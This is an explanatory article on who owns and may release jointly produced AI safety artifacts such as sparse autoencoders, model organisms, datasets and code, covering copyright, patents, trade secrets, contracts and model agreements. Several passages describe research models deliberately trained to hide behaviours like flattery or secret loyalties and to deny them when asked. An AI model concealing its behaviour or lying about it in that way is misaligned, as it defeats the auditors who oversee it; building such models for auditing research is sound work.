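# Who owns and who may release jointly produced AI safety artifacts: background IP, foreground IP and model licences

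## The artifacts and the legal rights that can attach to them

AI safety research is often joint work. A company that develops a language model supplies the model or access to it, and a university or non-profit institute supplies researchers, data and code. Besides a paper, they produce trained weights (the numbers that make up a neural network), datasets and software that other researchers could use. These other products are called research artifacts, and the legal rights in them are called intellectual property (IP).

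Suppose a laboratory gives a university its model, the university trains something on it, and both want to publish the result online. Who may publish it depends partly on who owns it, and often more on the conditions attached to the materials used to make it.

### Four kinds of artifact

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and each list mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to rewrite those activations as a few active "features", which researchers try to name by looking at the texts where each one appears. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Training them took about 15% as much computing as training the larger of the two models. A transcoder is a similar network trained to reproduce what one of the model's layers computes. *Gemma Scope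 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released both kinds for the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. An SAE is a separate file, but it works only with the model whose activations it reads.

Model organisms, a term borrowed from biology, are models that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that others can test whether their methods find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 of them, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked.

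Datasets in this field often consist of model-written text. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* announced a model with a hidden objective and the data used to train it. Anthropic says part of the training used pairs of answers sampled from the model itself, one revealing the objective and one concealing it.

Code ranges from training scripts to complete tools. With the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind also published Mishax, the software it uses for much of its interpretability work.

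The legal position of these releases depends heavily on who owns the underlying model. Google trained its SAEs on its own models, so it held the rights in both. The same was true of Alibaba Cloud and Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for its Qwen models. The AuditBench models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so their makers also needed Meta's permission. A release can also carry several licences at once. The paper by Sheshadri and colleagues is under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, but a licence on a paper grants no rights in the weights, data or code that the paper describes.

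### The rights and how they arise

Copyright protects the way a person has expressed something, and it arises without an application. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protection exists once an author has fixed an original work in a tangible medium, such as a file on a disk. The work need not be novel or ingenious. The congressional committee report printed with the statute counts databases and computer programs as literary works, but programs only so far as they contain the programmer's own expression. Copyright does not cover ideas, procedures or methods of operation. A university that writes a training script therefore has copyright in the script, but copyright does not stop others from writing a new script for the same method. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because a training run computes them rather than a person writing them. That uncertainty matters most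 for the licences of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download).

A patent can protect the method itself, but someone has to apply for it, and the invention has to be new. US law allows patents on any "new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter", according to the statute quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011). A partner who hopes to patent a new way of probing models will usually want to file before anybody publishes it.

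Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The weights of a closed model, one whose developer does not publish them, fit this description well until the developer posts them for download. The law does not protect against a rival who reaches the same result independently or by reverse engineering, but it does cover a partner who received the secret under a duty of confidence and then disclosed it without consent. A laboratory that gives its closed weights to a university without confidentiality terms therefore risks losing trade secret protection for them, because a court may later question whether it took reasonable measures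 to keep them secret.

Datasets can attract a further right in Europe, usually called the database right. Under a 1996 EU directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of them. This right requires no creativity, unlike copyright in a database, which the directive grants only if the selection or arrangement of the contents is the author's own intellectual creation. The database right lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term for the resulting database. It belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU, such as nationals or residents of a member state and companies based there. An American university that builds an evaluation dataset alone therefore does not get the right, though a European partner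 in the same project might.

Contract differs from all of these rights because the parties create the obligations themselves, and they can do so for material that no other right protects. The classic American example is *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (Easterbrook, 1996). ProCD had compiled a database of telephone listings from more than 3,000 directories at a cost of over $10 million. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer edition, ignored a licence term that limited it to non-commercial use, and resold the listings online. Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court, assumed that nobody had copyright in the listings but still enforced the licence. He held that Zeidenberg had formed a contract by using the software after a chance to read the terms, which appeared on the screen each time the program ran.

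### Rights against everyone and promises between two

The ProCD opinion also explains why it matters whether someone holds a copyright or only a contractual right. Copyright is "a right against the world", Easterbrook wrote, while contracts generally affect only the people who made them. Someone who found a copy of the ProCD disc in the street would not have agreed to any contract, so they could use the listings freely. They could not copy the search program on the disc, because copyright in the program would apply with or without an agreement.

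An SAE raises the same issue as the disc. If a university promises a laboratory that it will keep an SAE private, and somebody at the university then posts it, the university has broken its promise and the laboratory can sue it. A stranger who downloads the file has made no such promise. If copyright covers the file, the laboratory can act against the stranger too. If it does not, the laboratory probably has to rely on trade secret law and show that the stranger knew or had reason to know that the file had come from someone who was bound to keep it secret.

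The distinction is less clear than the street example suggests. In a comment on the case, Thomas Field accepts part of its result but finds the distinction inadequate where a contract binds every possible buyer. A model that people can get only by clicking "I agree" is in roughly this position. In practice its terms apply to nearly everyone, at least until someone posts another copy that people can get without agreeing to them.

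European law is similar. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ryanair Ltd v PR Aviation BV* (2015), a price-comparison site had automatically collected flight data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade this. The Dutch appeal court had found no substantial investment in creating the data set, and the case reached the Court of Justice on the assumption that neither copyright nor the database right protected it. The court held that the Database Directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting use by contract, subject to national law. The slightly odd result is that lawful users of a protected database have certain freedoms that no contract can remove, while users of an unprotected one lack those guarantees. However, the owner of unprotected data has no hold over outsiders. The law firm Elvinger Hoss points out that such terms may bind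 only people who knew of them and accepted them, and that the owner has to prove that they did.

### Ownership, assignment and licence

The owner of a right can assign it, which transfers ownership to someone else, or license it, which permits others to do what they otherwise could not while the owner keeps the right. An owner who grants a non-exclusive licence can give the same permission to any number of other people, as with code published under an open-source licence. An exclusive licence reserves the permitted use to one licensee and usually excludes even the owner.

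US copyright law treats an exclusive licence as a kind of transfer. PolicyRisk's *Title 17 Copyrights*, an unofficial rendering of the statute, lists it beside assignment and leaves the non-exclusive licence out. The classification has a practical effect. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, a transfer is valid only if the owner, or the owner's authorised agent, has signed something in writing, so an email thread in which two research leads agree that "the code is yours" may leave ownership exactly where it was. A few other rules from the same chapter bear directly on shared research:

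- Owning a copy is separate from owning the copyright. A laboratory that sends a university a drive full of code has not, by that alone, given it any copyright in the code.
- An owner can split a copyright and transfer the parts separately, for example the right to distribute a dataset without the right to adapt it.
- A non-exclusive licence in a signed document survives a later sale of the copyright, if the licensee had it first. A university with such a licence keeps it when the laboratory sells its code to another company.

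The wording of an agreement can decide who owns a result, and the best-known example comes from a collaboration much like those in AI safety. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow around 1988 and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. His supervisor then sent him to Cetus, a small company, to learn a laboratory technique. For access, he had to sign a visitor agreement stating that he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to Cetus whatever he invented as a result of that access. Over nine months there, he and Cetus employees devised a way to measure HIV in blood. Stanford later obtained three patents on the method and sued Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus.

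Stanford lost because the federal appeals court for patent cases read its form as a promise to transfer rights in the future and the Cetus form as an immediate transfer, which therefore took effect first. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the outcome on a different question, holding that federal research funding does not by itself make a university the owner of its employees' inventions. It expressly declined to review the appeals court's reading of the two forms. The appeals court has kept to that reading. In *Omni MedSci v. Apple* (2021, text on FindLaw), it held that a university bylaw about who would own patents did not automatically transfer them. A doctoral student who signs a visitor agreement on arrival at an AI laboratory is in Holodniy's position, and probably has not compared its wording with the university's agreement either.

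### Why organisations sign the contracts

Most researchers do not own the copyright in what they write at work. In the United States, the employer counts as the author of a "work made for hire", which includes anything an employee prepares within the scope of the job (definition reprinted in the AAUP's *Relevant Statutory Provisions*). In Britain, section 11 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* makes the employer the first owner of work an employee makes in the course of employment, unless they have agreed otherwise. Two researchers at different institutions therefore usually cannot license the code from a joint experiment to each other, and their employers have to sign the licence instead.

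British law has no special rule for students, as the UK government's guidance *Ownership of copyright works* explains, so the ordinary rules apply, and a lecturer should not claim joint ownership of a student's work without having contributed substantially to it. A student who writes the evaluation code for a joint project and is not an employee may well own that code personally until a signed document transfers it. Under US patent law, employment alone does not give an employer ownership of an employee's invention, as Stanford learned. A university can promise a partner only the rights it holds, so it needs assignments from everyone on the project before it signs an agreement with that partner.

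### Three layers of permission

IP Australia, the Australian government's intellectual property office, sorts the material in a collaboration by where it came from. Background IP is what a partner created before the project or outside it. Project IP is what the partners create together, and many contracts call it foreground IP or results. Third-party IP belongs to someone outside the collaboration, and the partners need the owner's agreement to use it. A release must therefore have a separate permission for each of these three kinds of IP.

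The contract between the partners determines who owns the new artifact and whether the other partner needs permission to publish it.

The second is the set of terms on the base model, which is the model the partners fine-tuned to make the artifact or trained the artifact on. If one partner supplied a closed model, these terms may be in the same contract as the first permission. If the partners downloaded an open-weight model, the terms are in a public licence from a developer who may not know about the project.

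The third is the terms on the data and code used to make the artifact. A single project can involve several sets of terms, as AuditBench shows. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models from Llama, so the Llama terms matter for those weights. They repeated the suite on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, so the Qwen terms matter for that second set of weights. They built their auditing agent with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software toolkit whose terms matter for the agent.

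A release must comply with every licence and agreement that covers the artifact. If two universities agree in writing that each may publish everything, their agreement does not expand what Meta has permitted, because Meta is not a party to it. Likewise, a university that has promised to let its partner review the weights before they go online must still do so, even if the model licence is permissive. IP Australia advises settling ownership before any collaboration starts, because even the earliest stages of work can create important rights.

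## How contracts sort background from foreground

Whether a contract counts an item as background or foreground affects what each partner may do with it. For example, a university may own an SAE that it trained on a laboratory's model, or at least have a lasting right to use the SAE, while its right to use the model ends with the project.

The terms background and foreground are older than sideground and postground. The usual account credits the full set of four to Ove Granstrand of Chalmers University of Technology, in a 2001 European Commission report. That report appears to be *IPR Aspects of Internet Collaborations*, which came out of a workshop with several contributors, so he may not deserve sole credit. According to Times Higher Education in 2001, the report found that standard contracts were increasing tension between academics, who usually want to publish, and companies, which want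 to keep discoveries secret until they can exploit them.

Bogers, Bekkers and Granstrand (2012), in *Intellectual Property and Licensing Strategies in Open Collaborative Innovation*, cite the Commission's reports of 2001 and 2002 for the underlying idea, which is to separate knowledge developed before, during, beside and after a collaboration. They define the terms as follows:

- Background is existing knowledge that a partner puts into the collaboration.
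- Foreground is knowledge that the collaboration creates.
- Sideground is relevant knowledge that a partner develops in-house while the collaboration is running.
- Postground is relevant knowledge that a partner develops in-house after the collaboration has formally finished.

In the typical alliance they describe, two companies license their background to each other, share the foreground, and keep their sideground and postground to themselves.

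Contracts often use fewer than four terms. Granstrand sat on the expert group behind Adams, Cameron and colleagues' 2002 report, *Role & Strategic Use of Intellectual Property Rights in International Research Collaborations*, which uses only the older pair, background and foreground, in its guidance on what partners bring and make. *Research-Contracts-2014* (HTP Graphics, 2014), a guide for research institutions, notes that contracts frequently include sideground in the definition of background. It also explains that the sideground category exists to stop a contract from accidentally covering other people's work at the same institution.

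### A project with three partners

Suppose a laboratory, a university and a non-profit agree to spend a year testing whether SAEs can reveal a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. The laboratory brings a language model and the software library it uses for training. The university brings a set of prompts and an unpublished method for training SAEs. The non-profit brings an evaluation harness, a program that puts test questions to a model and scores the answers.

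During the year, a doctoral student at the university runs the prompts through the model and stores the activations. The student then trains an SAE on them, using the university's method and the laboratory's library, and rewrites parts of the library to make it faster. An engineer at the laboratory fine-tunes the model to conceal a behaviour and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights after training. The non-profit tests the checkpoint with its harness and uses another company's model to write a short label for each SAE feature. It also writes new tests for the harness that year, but for a different client.

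Three months after the project ends, the student is still looking through the SAE and finds a feature that is active whenever the model is concealing something.

### What the definitions turn on

The simplest test comes from imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium. Its *FAQ about Intellectual Property Rights (IPR)*, which covers joint projects with companies, defines background as knowledge that existed when the project started and foreground as what the partners develop during the project and in carrying it out. Anything they develop in the same period for other reasons is sideground. Classification therefore depends on both the date and the purpose of the work, so the tests that the non-profit wrote for its other client are sideground.

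The British model contracts work differently. The UK government publishes them in *University and business collaboration agreements* (2016), known as the Lambert toolkit. Seven are for two partners and four are for larger groups. All are for use under English law, and they are voluntary. In *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A*, which splits the results between a university and a company, background is anything other than a result that one party provides to the other for use in the project, whether before or after signing.

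Under this wording, the non-profit's new tests become background if it hands them over in October for the partners to run. If the laboratory keeps part of its library on its own servers and never provides it, that part is not background, however old it is. The laboratory still owns it, but the university gets no licence to use it and may later be unable to repeat its own experiment.

Results under Agreement 4A include information, data, techniques and software that the parties identify, first write down or develop in the course of the project. The word "identified" is useful in interpretability research because a feature is arguably a fact about the model that existed before the project, but it still counts as a result if somebody first identifies it during the project.

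American practice leans more heavily on patents. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), a membership body, publishes notes on what universities and companies usually want from a research contract. Its *Contract Accord 5* (2019) defines background as any IP that the university, the company or a third party owns or controls and that exists before or outside the research agreement. This includes sideground. *Contract Accord 6* (2019) limits foreground to potentially patentable inventions conceived and reduced to practice (roughly, made to work) during the research. Software, copyright and other research results each have a separate accord.

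Under that definition, an improvement to the university's SAE method might be foreground, but the stored activations and the labels are not, and the trained weights probably aren't either. If a safety project's contract copies a patent-based definition without adding terms for data, weights and code, it does not allocate most of what the project will produce.

Who did the work usually determines who owns a result, but not whether it counts as foreground. UIDP mentions, however, that a contract may define foreground as only what the university's employees invent, which would exclude an invention made by the laboratory's engineer alone.

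None of these definitions depends directly on who paid, but funding can still affect how work is classified and who has rights in it. Agreement 4A has optional wording that ends the project early if an outside funder withdraws, and work done after that date is not part of the project. UIDP says a company rarely gets rights in later research that it did not fund. If US federal money helped develop potentially patentable background, the government has at least a limited licence to it, and UIDP advises the university to say so in the contract.

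### Drafting the boundary

The description of the project probably matters more than the definitions. Agreement 4A defines the project as the programme of work in an attached plan, so the plan determines what counts as a result. A plan that reads "interpretability research on language models" could cover much of what the university's group does in a year, including an SAE that a colleague of the student trains on another model. A plan that reads "train SAEs on the laboratory's model, fine-tune one version to conceal a behaviour, and test whether the SAEs reveal it" would not cover the colleague's work.

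A plan can also be too narrow. Nobody in the invented case planned to speed up the laboratory's library, so the partners could later disagree about whether the student did so in the course of the project or as a favour to the engineers. They could avoid this by stating in the plan that the project includes changes to the partners' tools.

The start date needs the same care, because researchers often begin work before the contract is signed. Agreement 4A covers this early work by applying retrospectively. If the parties sign in March and give January as the start date, the SAE that the student trained in February is a result. An SAE trained in a pilot study the previous autumn is background if the university provides it for the project.

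#### The list of background

Partners then have to decide whether to list their background, and whether an unlisted item can still count. At imec the list is compulsory. Partners can add background or sideground later by written notice if the project's steering committee approves, but they cannot remove anything. imec also recommends taking a snapshot of existing source code before the project starts and depositing it, confidentially with imec or with an online registration service, so that the partners can tell old code from new. For the invented case, the equivalent would be a dated copy of the library and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) of the model's weights.

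Under Agreement 4A, the project plan specifies the background that each party must supply, and there is no separate list. Other material that the parties hand over for the project also counts as background.

Universities and companies often disagree about how much background the university should list. Companies worry about blocking background, meaning IP they did not know about that stops them from using the results they paid for, so they would like access to relevant IP from anywhere in the university. A university can't easily promise this, because it may not know what every research group has made, and a broad promise could restrict the use of work by people who have nothing to do with the project. UIDP describes several ways to narrow the definition, such as covering only IP on which the lead researcher is a named inventor or developer, or only the output of a single laboratory. Some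 universities would rather keep background out of the contract. As a compromise, UIDP suggests that the university make reasonable efforts to find and disclose related background and, when it later signs a licence, confirm that to the best of its knowledge it has disclosed all of its own IP that would block the company.

For AI safety projects, a compulsory list seems the better choice, since the partners usually bring only a few large items and can identify each one exactly. If a partner forgets to list an item, however, the others have no clear right to use it. An open definition avoids that problem but makes disputes harder to resolve, because three years later nobody may remember which functions a library contained at the start. Bogers et al. warn that the line between background and sideground is particularly hard to prove.

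#### Exclusions

A partner can also list an item but exclude parts of it. The laboratory might offer one version of its model and exclude the training data and all later versions. Some standard exclusions suit AI research badly. Partners in imec's projects normally get access to each other's object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, and can see the source code only if they prove that the object code is not enough. This rule makes little sense for a training library that the student has to read and modify.

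The same rules bar partners from bringing in or using anything that would force them to release project material on open-source terms, unless the steering committee has approved it. This protects companies that plan to sell the results. Using the non-profit's harness could break the rule if it contains code under such a licence, even if all three partners are happy to publish.

#### Material that belongs to someone else

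Partners often contribute material they do not own. For example, the university's prompt set might include questions copied from a public benchmark. Agreement 4A expressly includes third-party material in background and leaves ownership with the contributing party "or its licensors". Each party licenses its background to the other, but if the benchmark's owner forbids commercial use, the agreement does not give the laboratory permission to use the questions commercially.

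The agreement offers two ways to allocate this risk. In one version, each party promises that, as far as it knows after asking the staff involved, the use of its background will not infringe anyone's rights, but it does not have to search public registers. In the other version, neither party makes this promise. A university with a prompt set of uncertain origin will be tempted by the second version, but its partners would do better to ask for a list of the prompts' sources. Adams and colleagues recommend checking third-party rights carefully before a project begins, because these rights can obstruct both the research and the later use of its results.

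They call it futile to draft for every possible outcome, because research often produces something other than what the partners planned. They advise covering the significant possibilities and perhaps agreeing on when to renegotiate. They also noted in 2002 that lawsuits between research partners had been very rare, because companies wanted a good reputation for the next project. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide where background IP ends.

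### Sorting what the project produced

The table applies the usual four-way division to the invented case. The classification is the same whether or not the laboratory has published its model's weights.

| Item | Class | Reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | Foreground | The student produced them in carrying out the project. | They come from the laboratory's model and the university's prompts, which are both background. |
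| SAE | Foreground | The student trained it for the project. | The training method remains the university's background. |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Foreground that contains background | The engineer changed the weights during the project. | Most of what the checkpoint can do comes from the laboratory's original weights. |
| Improved library | Foreground changes to a background library | The student wrote the changes for the project. | Without a dated copy of the original, the partners may be unable to separate the two. |
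| Labels written by a model | Foreground | The non-profit generated them for the project. | Copyright may not cover them, and the terms of the other company's model still apply. |
| Feature found after the project | Postground | The student found it after the end date. | It is in a foreground SAE, and studying it further requires the background model. |

Something can be foreground even if no IP right protects it. Under Agreement 4A, results include information and data, so the labels are results whether or not anyone has copyright in them. However, the agreement assigns the IP rights in the results, and if the labels carry no such rights, the assignment transfers nothing in them. The partners can then rely only on their promises to each other about use and confidentiality.

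None of the three sets of rules uses the word postground, and in most contracts the feature discovered after the project ended falls outside the project, so the university does not have to share it. But the student may not be able to do much with it. Under Agreement 4A, the university can keep using the SAE for research even if the laboratory owns it, but its licence to the model was only for the project. The student can still study the stored activations, but cannot run new text through the model to check what the feature does unless the laboratory agrees or has published the weights under a licence that allows it. A university that expects to do follow-up work should ask for a longer licence to the background at the start, while it still has bargaining power.

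A similar problem arises when a partner leaves early. If the non-profit withdrew after six months, the others might still need its harness to finish the evaluation. In *The challenge of closing open innovation*, Granstrand and Holgersson call separating and allocating rights at that stage the IP disassembly problem. They argue that terms agreed at the outset can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

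### Improvements to background

The checkpoint and the library are the hardest items to handle because each is new work built into something old. The library's old and new code are at least separable line by line, but fine-tuning may change every weight in the checkpoint slightly. If W is the laboratory's original weights and Δ is the changes, the file contains only the sums W + Δ, and no part of it is purely new. Anyone with both versions can find Δ by subtraction, and some fine-tuning methods store it as a separate file. But Δ is of little use without W, so whoever owns the improvement still depends on the owner of the model.

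Some contracts give ownership of an improvement to whoever owns the background IP, and others give it to whoever made the improvement.

Agreement 4A contains an optional clause of the first kind, which gives the company all results directly related to the "development, enhancement or use" of its background, among other things. That may be a reasonable limit for a manufacturer whose background is a particular chemical. But when the background is a language model, almost everything in the project relates directly to its use, including the checkpoint, the activations, the SAE and the labels. The student's changes to the library would also go to the laboratory.

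The university can ask for a matching clause, also provided in the model agreement, that covers results related to its own background. But the SAE is directly related to the use of both the laboratory's model and the university's method, so both clauses would apply, and the contract has no rule for which prevails. Another option gives the university everything that does not go to the laboratory, which removes the overlap but in this case leaves the university with very little. The best option for a project like this is probably a third one in the same document, in which the parties describe the specific kinds of result that each will own. They could write that the university owns SAEs and the laboratory owns fine-tuned versions of its model.

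When the company takes ownership of an improvement, the university can lose the right to publish it as well as the title. The university "now assigns" its rights, so the transfer takes effect immediately wherever the law allows. Stanford lost its case over similar wording. The university keeps a permanent free right to use the results for teaching and research, although the parties can exclude projects with outside partners from that right. The results also become the company's confidential information. The company can stop the university from publishing them if they cannot be patented or otherwise registered, or if it chooses not to patent or register them. This may well apply to model weights.

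Agreement 4A is for two parties. The nearest equivalent for three is the toolkit's Consortium Agreement C, which assigns each partner the results germane to its core business. A laboratory whose core business is language models would also have a strong claim to most of this project's results under that test.

Under Consortium Agreement A, by contrast, each partner owns the results it creates and gives the others a non-exclusive licence to use them for any purpose. According to the toolkit's *Model consortium agreements* (2018), this suits funders who want a level playing field, but is unlikely to be used where the funder requires an agreed plan for exploiting the results. UIDP describes a similar starting point for patents in the United States, where the party whose employees made an invention generally owns it. It advises partners to negotiate explicitly if the project is likely to improve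 a partner's background IP.

The university does much better under this approach. It owns the SAE and the changes to the library, and can use both with other partners as long as it does not need the laboratory's original code. The laboratory can keep using the faster library because it has a licence. Even if the student had made the checkpoint instead of the engineer, the university would own the changes but not control the checkpoint, because it would still need permission to use the original weights after the project.

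Laboratories understandably object to this, because a company that lends its model to ten universities does not want ten owners of slightly different improvements, any of whom might refuse permission or ask for money. A grant-back licence can meet that concern without transferring ownership. Under such a licence, as Bogers and his co-authors explain, whoever improves a licensed technology gives the original owner rights in the improvement. These can range from a right to be told about the improvement, through a right to use it, to rights as strong as ownership. If the university kept ownership of its changes to the library and gave the laboratory a permanent free licence to use them, the laboratory could maintain its software without asking anyone.

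Universities have good reason to hold out for something like this. Adams and colleagues advised public research organisations to be cautious about collaborations whose results they could neither own nor use, and warned that giving up too much could leave "black holes" in their future research. They also told large companies that flexibility about ownership could give them access to a wider range of knowledge. If a laboratory insists on owning every SAE trained on its model, the university may take its best method to another partner.

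## Who owns the results and what the other partners may do with them

Partners negotiate ownership of an artifact and permission to publish it separately. A university can give up ownership of an SAE and still be free to publish it, or own half of it and need its partner's signature before posting the file. For researchers who mainly want other people to use their work, permission usually matters more.

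Contracts tend to use one of four ownership rules: whoever creates a result owns it, one partner owns everything, the partners own the results jointly, or nobody owns them. Joint ownership can also arise by law when the partners have no agreement.

### The creator owns

Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027, the organisation that generates a result owns it, and the funder does not. Funded organisations, known as beneficiaries, sign a grant agreement based on a standard model. The detailed terms on background, results and access rights are in its *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022). The European Commission's June 2026 revision changed only the annex's ethics section.

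Suppose the laboratory, the university and the non-profit from the earlier example had a Horizon Europe grant. The university would own the SAE, provided the student who trained it had assigned any rights to the university. The laboratory would own the checkpoint that its engineer fine-tuned, and the non-profit would own the feature labels. Each could choose the release licence for its own artifact, subject to the base model's terms.

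Unless the beneficiaries agree otherwise, one that wants to release results must give the others at least 15 days' notice and enough information to judge the release. Another beneficiary can object within 15 days if it can show that the release would significantly harm its legitimate interests in its results or background. The release must then wait until the partners have dealt with the harm. The laboratory might have a good objection if the labels revealed something confidential about a closed model, but probably not if it simply wanted to be the only user of the SAE.

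The rule is harder to apply when two partners make one thing. Law Insider's *Common use of Joint Ownership Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause containing the test used in the EU's previous programme. Horizon Europe has kept that test, under which partners jointly own a result if they generated it jointly and cannot establish what each contributed, or cannot separate the contributions to protect them. Code often falls outside joint ownership because version control records who wrote each line. Weights may well be jointly owned, because if the laboratory's engineer collected the activations and the university's student trained the SAE on them, nobody can identify the laboratory's part of the file.

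### One partner owns everything

The University of Oxford has agreed to the opposite rule in its alliance with the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT). AI and machine learning is one of the alliance's five research areas. According to the university's summary for its researchers, *Oxford-EIT Strategic Alliance Agreement*, EIT owns all the IP from alliance projects, including any rights in the results, and is responsible for commercialising it.

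In return, EIT pays Oxford at least the full economic cost of each project. If a project reaches agreed milestones, EIT pays a further 10% of the project's cost for moderate success, 40% for significant success and 150% for "extraordinary success".

Oxford and the researchers on a project also keep the right to use the IP for teaching, research and clinical care. The university can sub-license the IP (pass on its permission) for teaching and research that it carries out alone or with others, but not to commercial third parties unless they are providing the university with a service. These rights are fairly generous for somebody who wants to continue an experiment, but they do not allow an ordinary open-source release. A permissive open-source licence lets any company use the code commercially, and Oxford cannot grant that permission.

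Two further limits could affect safety research in particular:

- If a result is a "platform", meaning a system whose primary purpose is discovering or generating information or materials, Oxford may not let a third party commercialise what somebody discovers with it. EIT asked for this because a drug company might otherwise pay Oxford to use a screening tool instead of paying EIT for access. An SAE is arguably a platform too, since its main purpose is to discover information about a model.
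- If Oxford trains an AI model on a dataset from a project, it may not give third parties commercial access to any version of that model. Researchers who fine-tuned a model organism on such a dataset could therefore not post the weights under a licence that permits commercial use, unless EIT agreed.

Papers are easier to publish. Researchers send EIT a paper 30 days before submission, or a poster, presentation or abstract 12 days before. EIT can require them to remove its confidential information, but it cannot make them remove the results themselves. It can also delay publication by up to 90 days to apply for protection. Theses go through the same review. The summary does not mention weights, datasets or code, so an Oxford group could be free to describe an SAE in a paper but still need EIT's approval to post the SAE itself.

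This arrangement makes more sense for a new drug than for a safety tool. A drug may need one owner willing to pay for trials, whereas an evaluation or an SAE is valuable mostly because many groups can run it and check each other's findings. A university negotiating similar terms for safety work should at least ask for a list of artifacts that it can release without further permission.

### Nobody owns

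The US AI Safety Institute Consortium took a different approach. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, announced the consortium in 2023. According to NIST, it brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. The consortium's December 2023 template for this agreement leaves the results unowned as far as possible, but does not change who owns the members' own materials.

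Its first important clause dedicates inventions from the consortium's work to the public domain. If a member and NIST devise a new way to probe a model for hidden behaviour, neither can patent the method and charge for it. The clause barely addresses trained weights, which are probably not inventions.

The parties separately promise not to enforce copyright in the results. This is slightly different from giving it up. The copyright in a test script may still exist, so someone outside the consortium has to work out whether the promise protects outsiders or only the other parties. An open-source licence on the script would settle this. NIST gives up little, because US law generally grants no copyright in what federal employees write as part of their jobs.

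Under the template's version of the rule on background, contributions such as a model, dataset or tool that a member brings in remain their owner's property. So a laboratory can let the consortium test its model without putting it in the public domain.

The next term prohibits others from modifying or reverse engineering a contribution, which is a problem for much of the research in this field. Fine-tuning a contributed model to hide a behaviour would modify it. Training an SAE on the model leaves its weights unchanged, but interpretability researchers often describe their work as reverse engineering neural networks, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that the term prohibits this too. A member that wanted to do either would need separate permission from the model's owner.

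The template also gives the consortium the first chance to publish. A university that has written an evaluation for one of the working groups therefore cannot put it online as soon as it is finished, even though nobody will enforce copyright in it. Public-domain terms determine who can stop others from using a result after its release, but they do not set the release date.

Finally, the agreement overrides click-through licences. If a researcher downloads a member's tool and clicks "I agree", the negotiated terms still govern its use. This clause is sensible for any collaboration, since the person clicking has often never seen the main contract. It works only between parties to the agreement, so if the tool contains a model from an outside company, that company's licence still applies.

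These terms suit a group that writes standards and measurement methods. They would not suit a joint project to build model organisms well, because such a project has to modify the main contribution.

These terms are also not standard for all of NIST's research. Its general template, NIST (2018), conveys no rights to background inventions. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* for consortia at its cybersecurity centre does have a public-domain clause like the one in the AI safety agreement.

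#### What replaced it

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency sent drafts to all original members with active agreements and expected work to resume in earnest in August.

Under the FAQs, a member's agreement must name everyone who takes part, including anyone who helps informally or briefly. Members may describe their involvement only in a fixed paragraph, and must send draft op-eds to NIST for clearance. The FAQs do not cover inventions, copyright or contributions, so a member should compare its amendment with the 2023 agreement before assuming that the public-domain terms still apply.

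### Joint ownership

Partners who cannot agree on an owner often write that they will own the results jointly, which sounds fair and lets them start work. But joint ownership has different legal consequences in different countries, and within a single country the consequences differ between copyright and patents.

#### When a work is joint

Under the U.S. Code, a joint work's authors own its copyright together. A work is joint if two or more authors intended, when they wrote it, to merge their contributions into "inseparable or interdependent parts of a unitary whole". The committee report printed with the statute gives the example of a novelist, who does not become a co-author of a film merely by hoping that somebody will adapt the book.

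The same reasoning applies to the software library in the earlier example, which the laboratory wrote before the project and the student later made faster. The improved version is probably a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, rather than a joint work. The university may own copyright in the student's changes, but this gives it no rights in the laboratory's original code.

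Even a large contribution may not make someone a joint author. Google's *Authorship in Open Source* discusses *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, a 2000 federal appeals court decision about the film *Malcolm X*. Jefri Aalmuhammed gave evidence that he had rewritten passages of the script, created at least two scenes and directed actors on the set. The court accepted that some of this could be copyrightable on its own, but held that he was not an author of the film, because an author in this sense was someone who superintended the whole work. Google concludes that it may be hard to establish an open-source project as a joint work without clear evidence that the contributors meant to be co-authors.

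If the contributors are not joint authors, each may own only its own part, and none can license the whole. A university that wants to benefit from the American rules on joint works should therefore have the partners state in writing that they intend to create a joint work.

Contributing only ideas is even riskier, because legal authorities disagree about whether a joint author must contribute something copyrightable (Lazerow, 2024, *Copyright Co-Owners*). A research lead who designed an experiment but wrote none of its code might own no share of the code.

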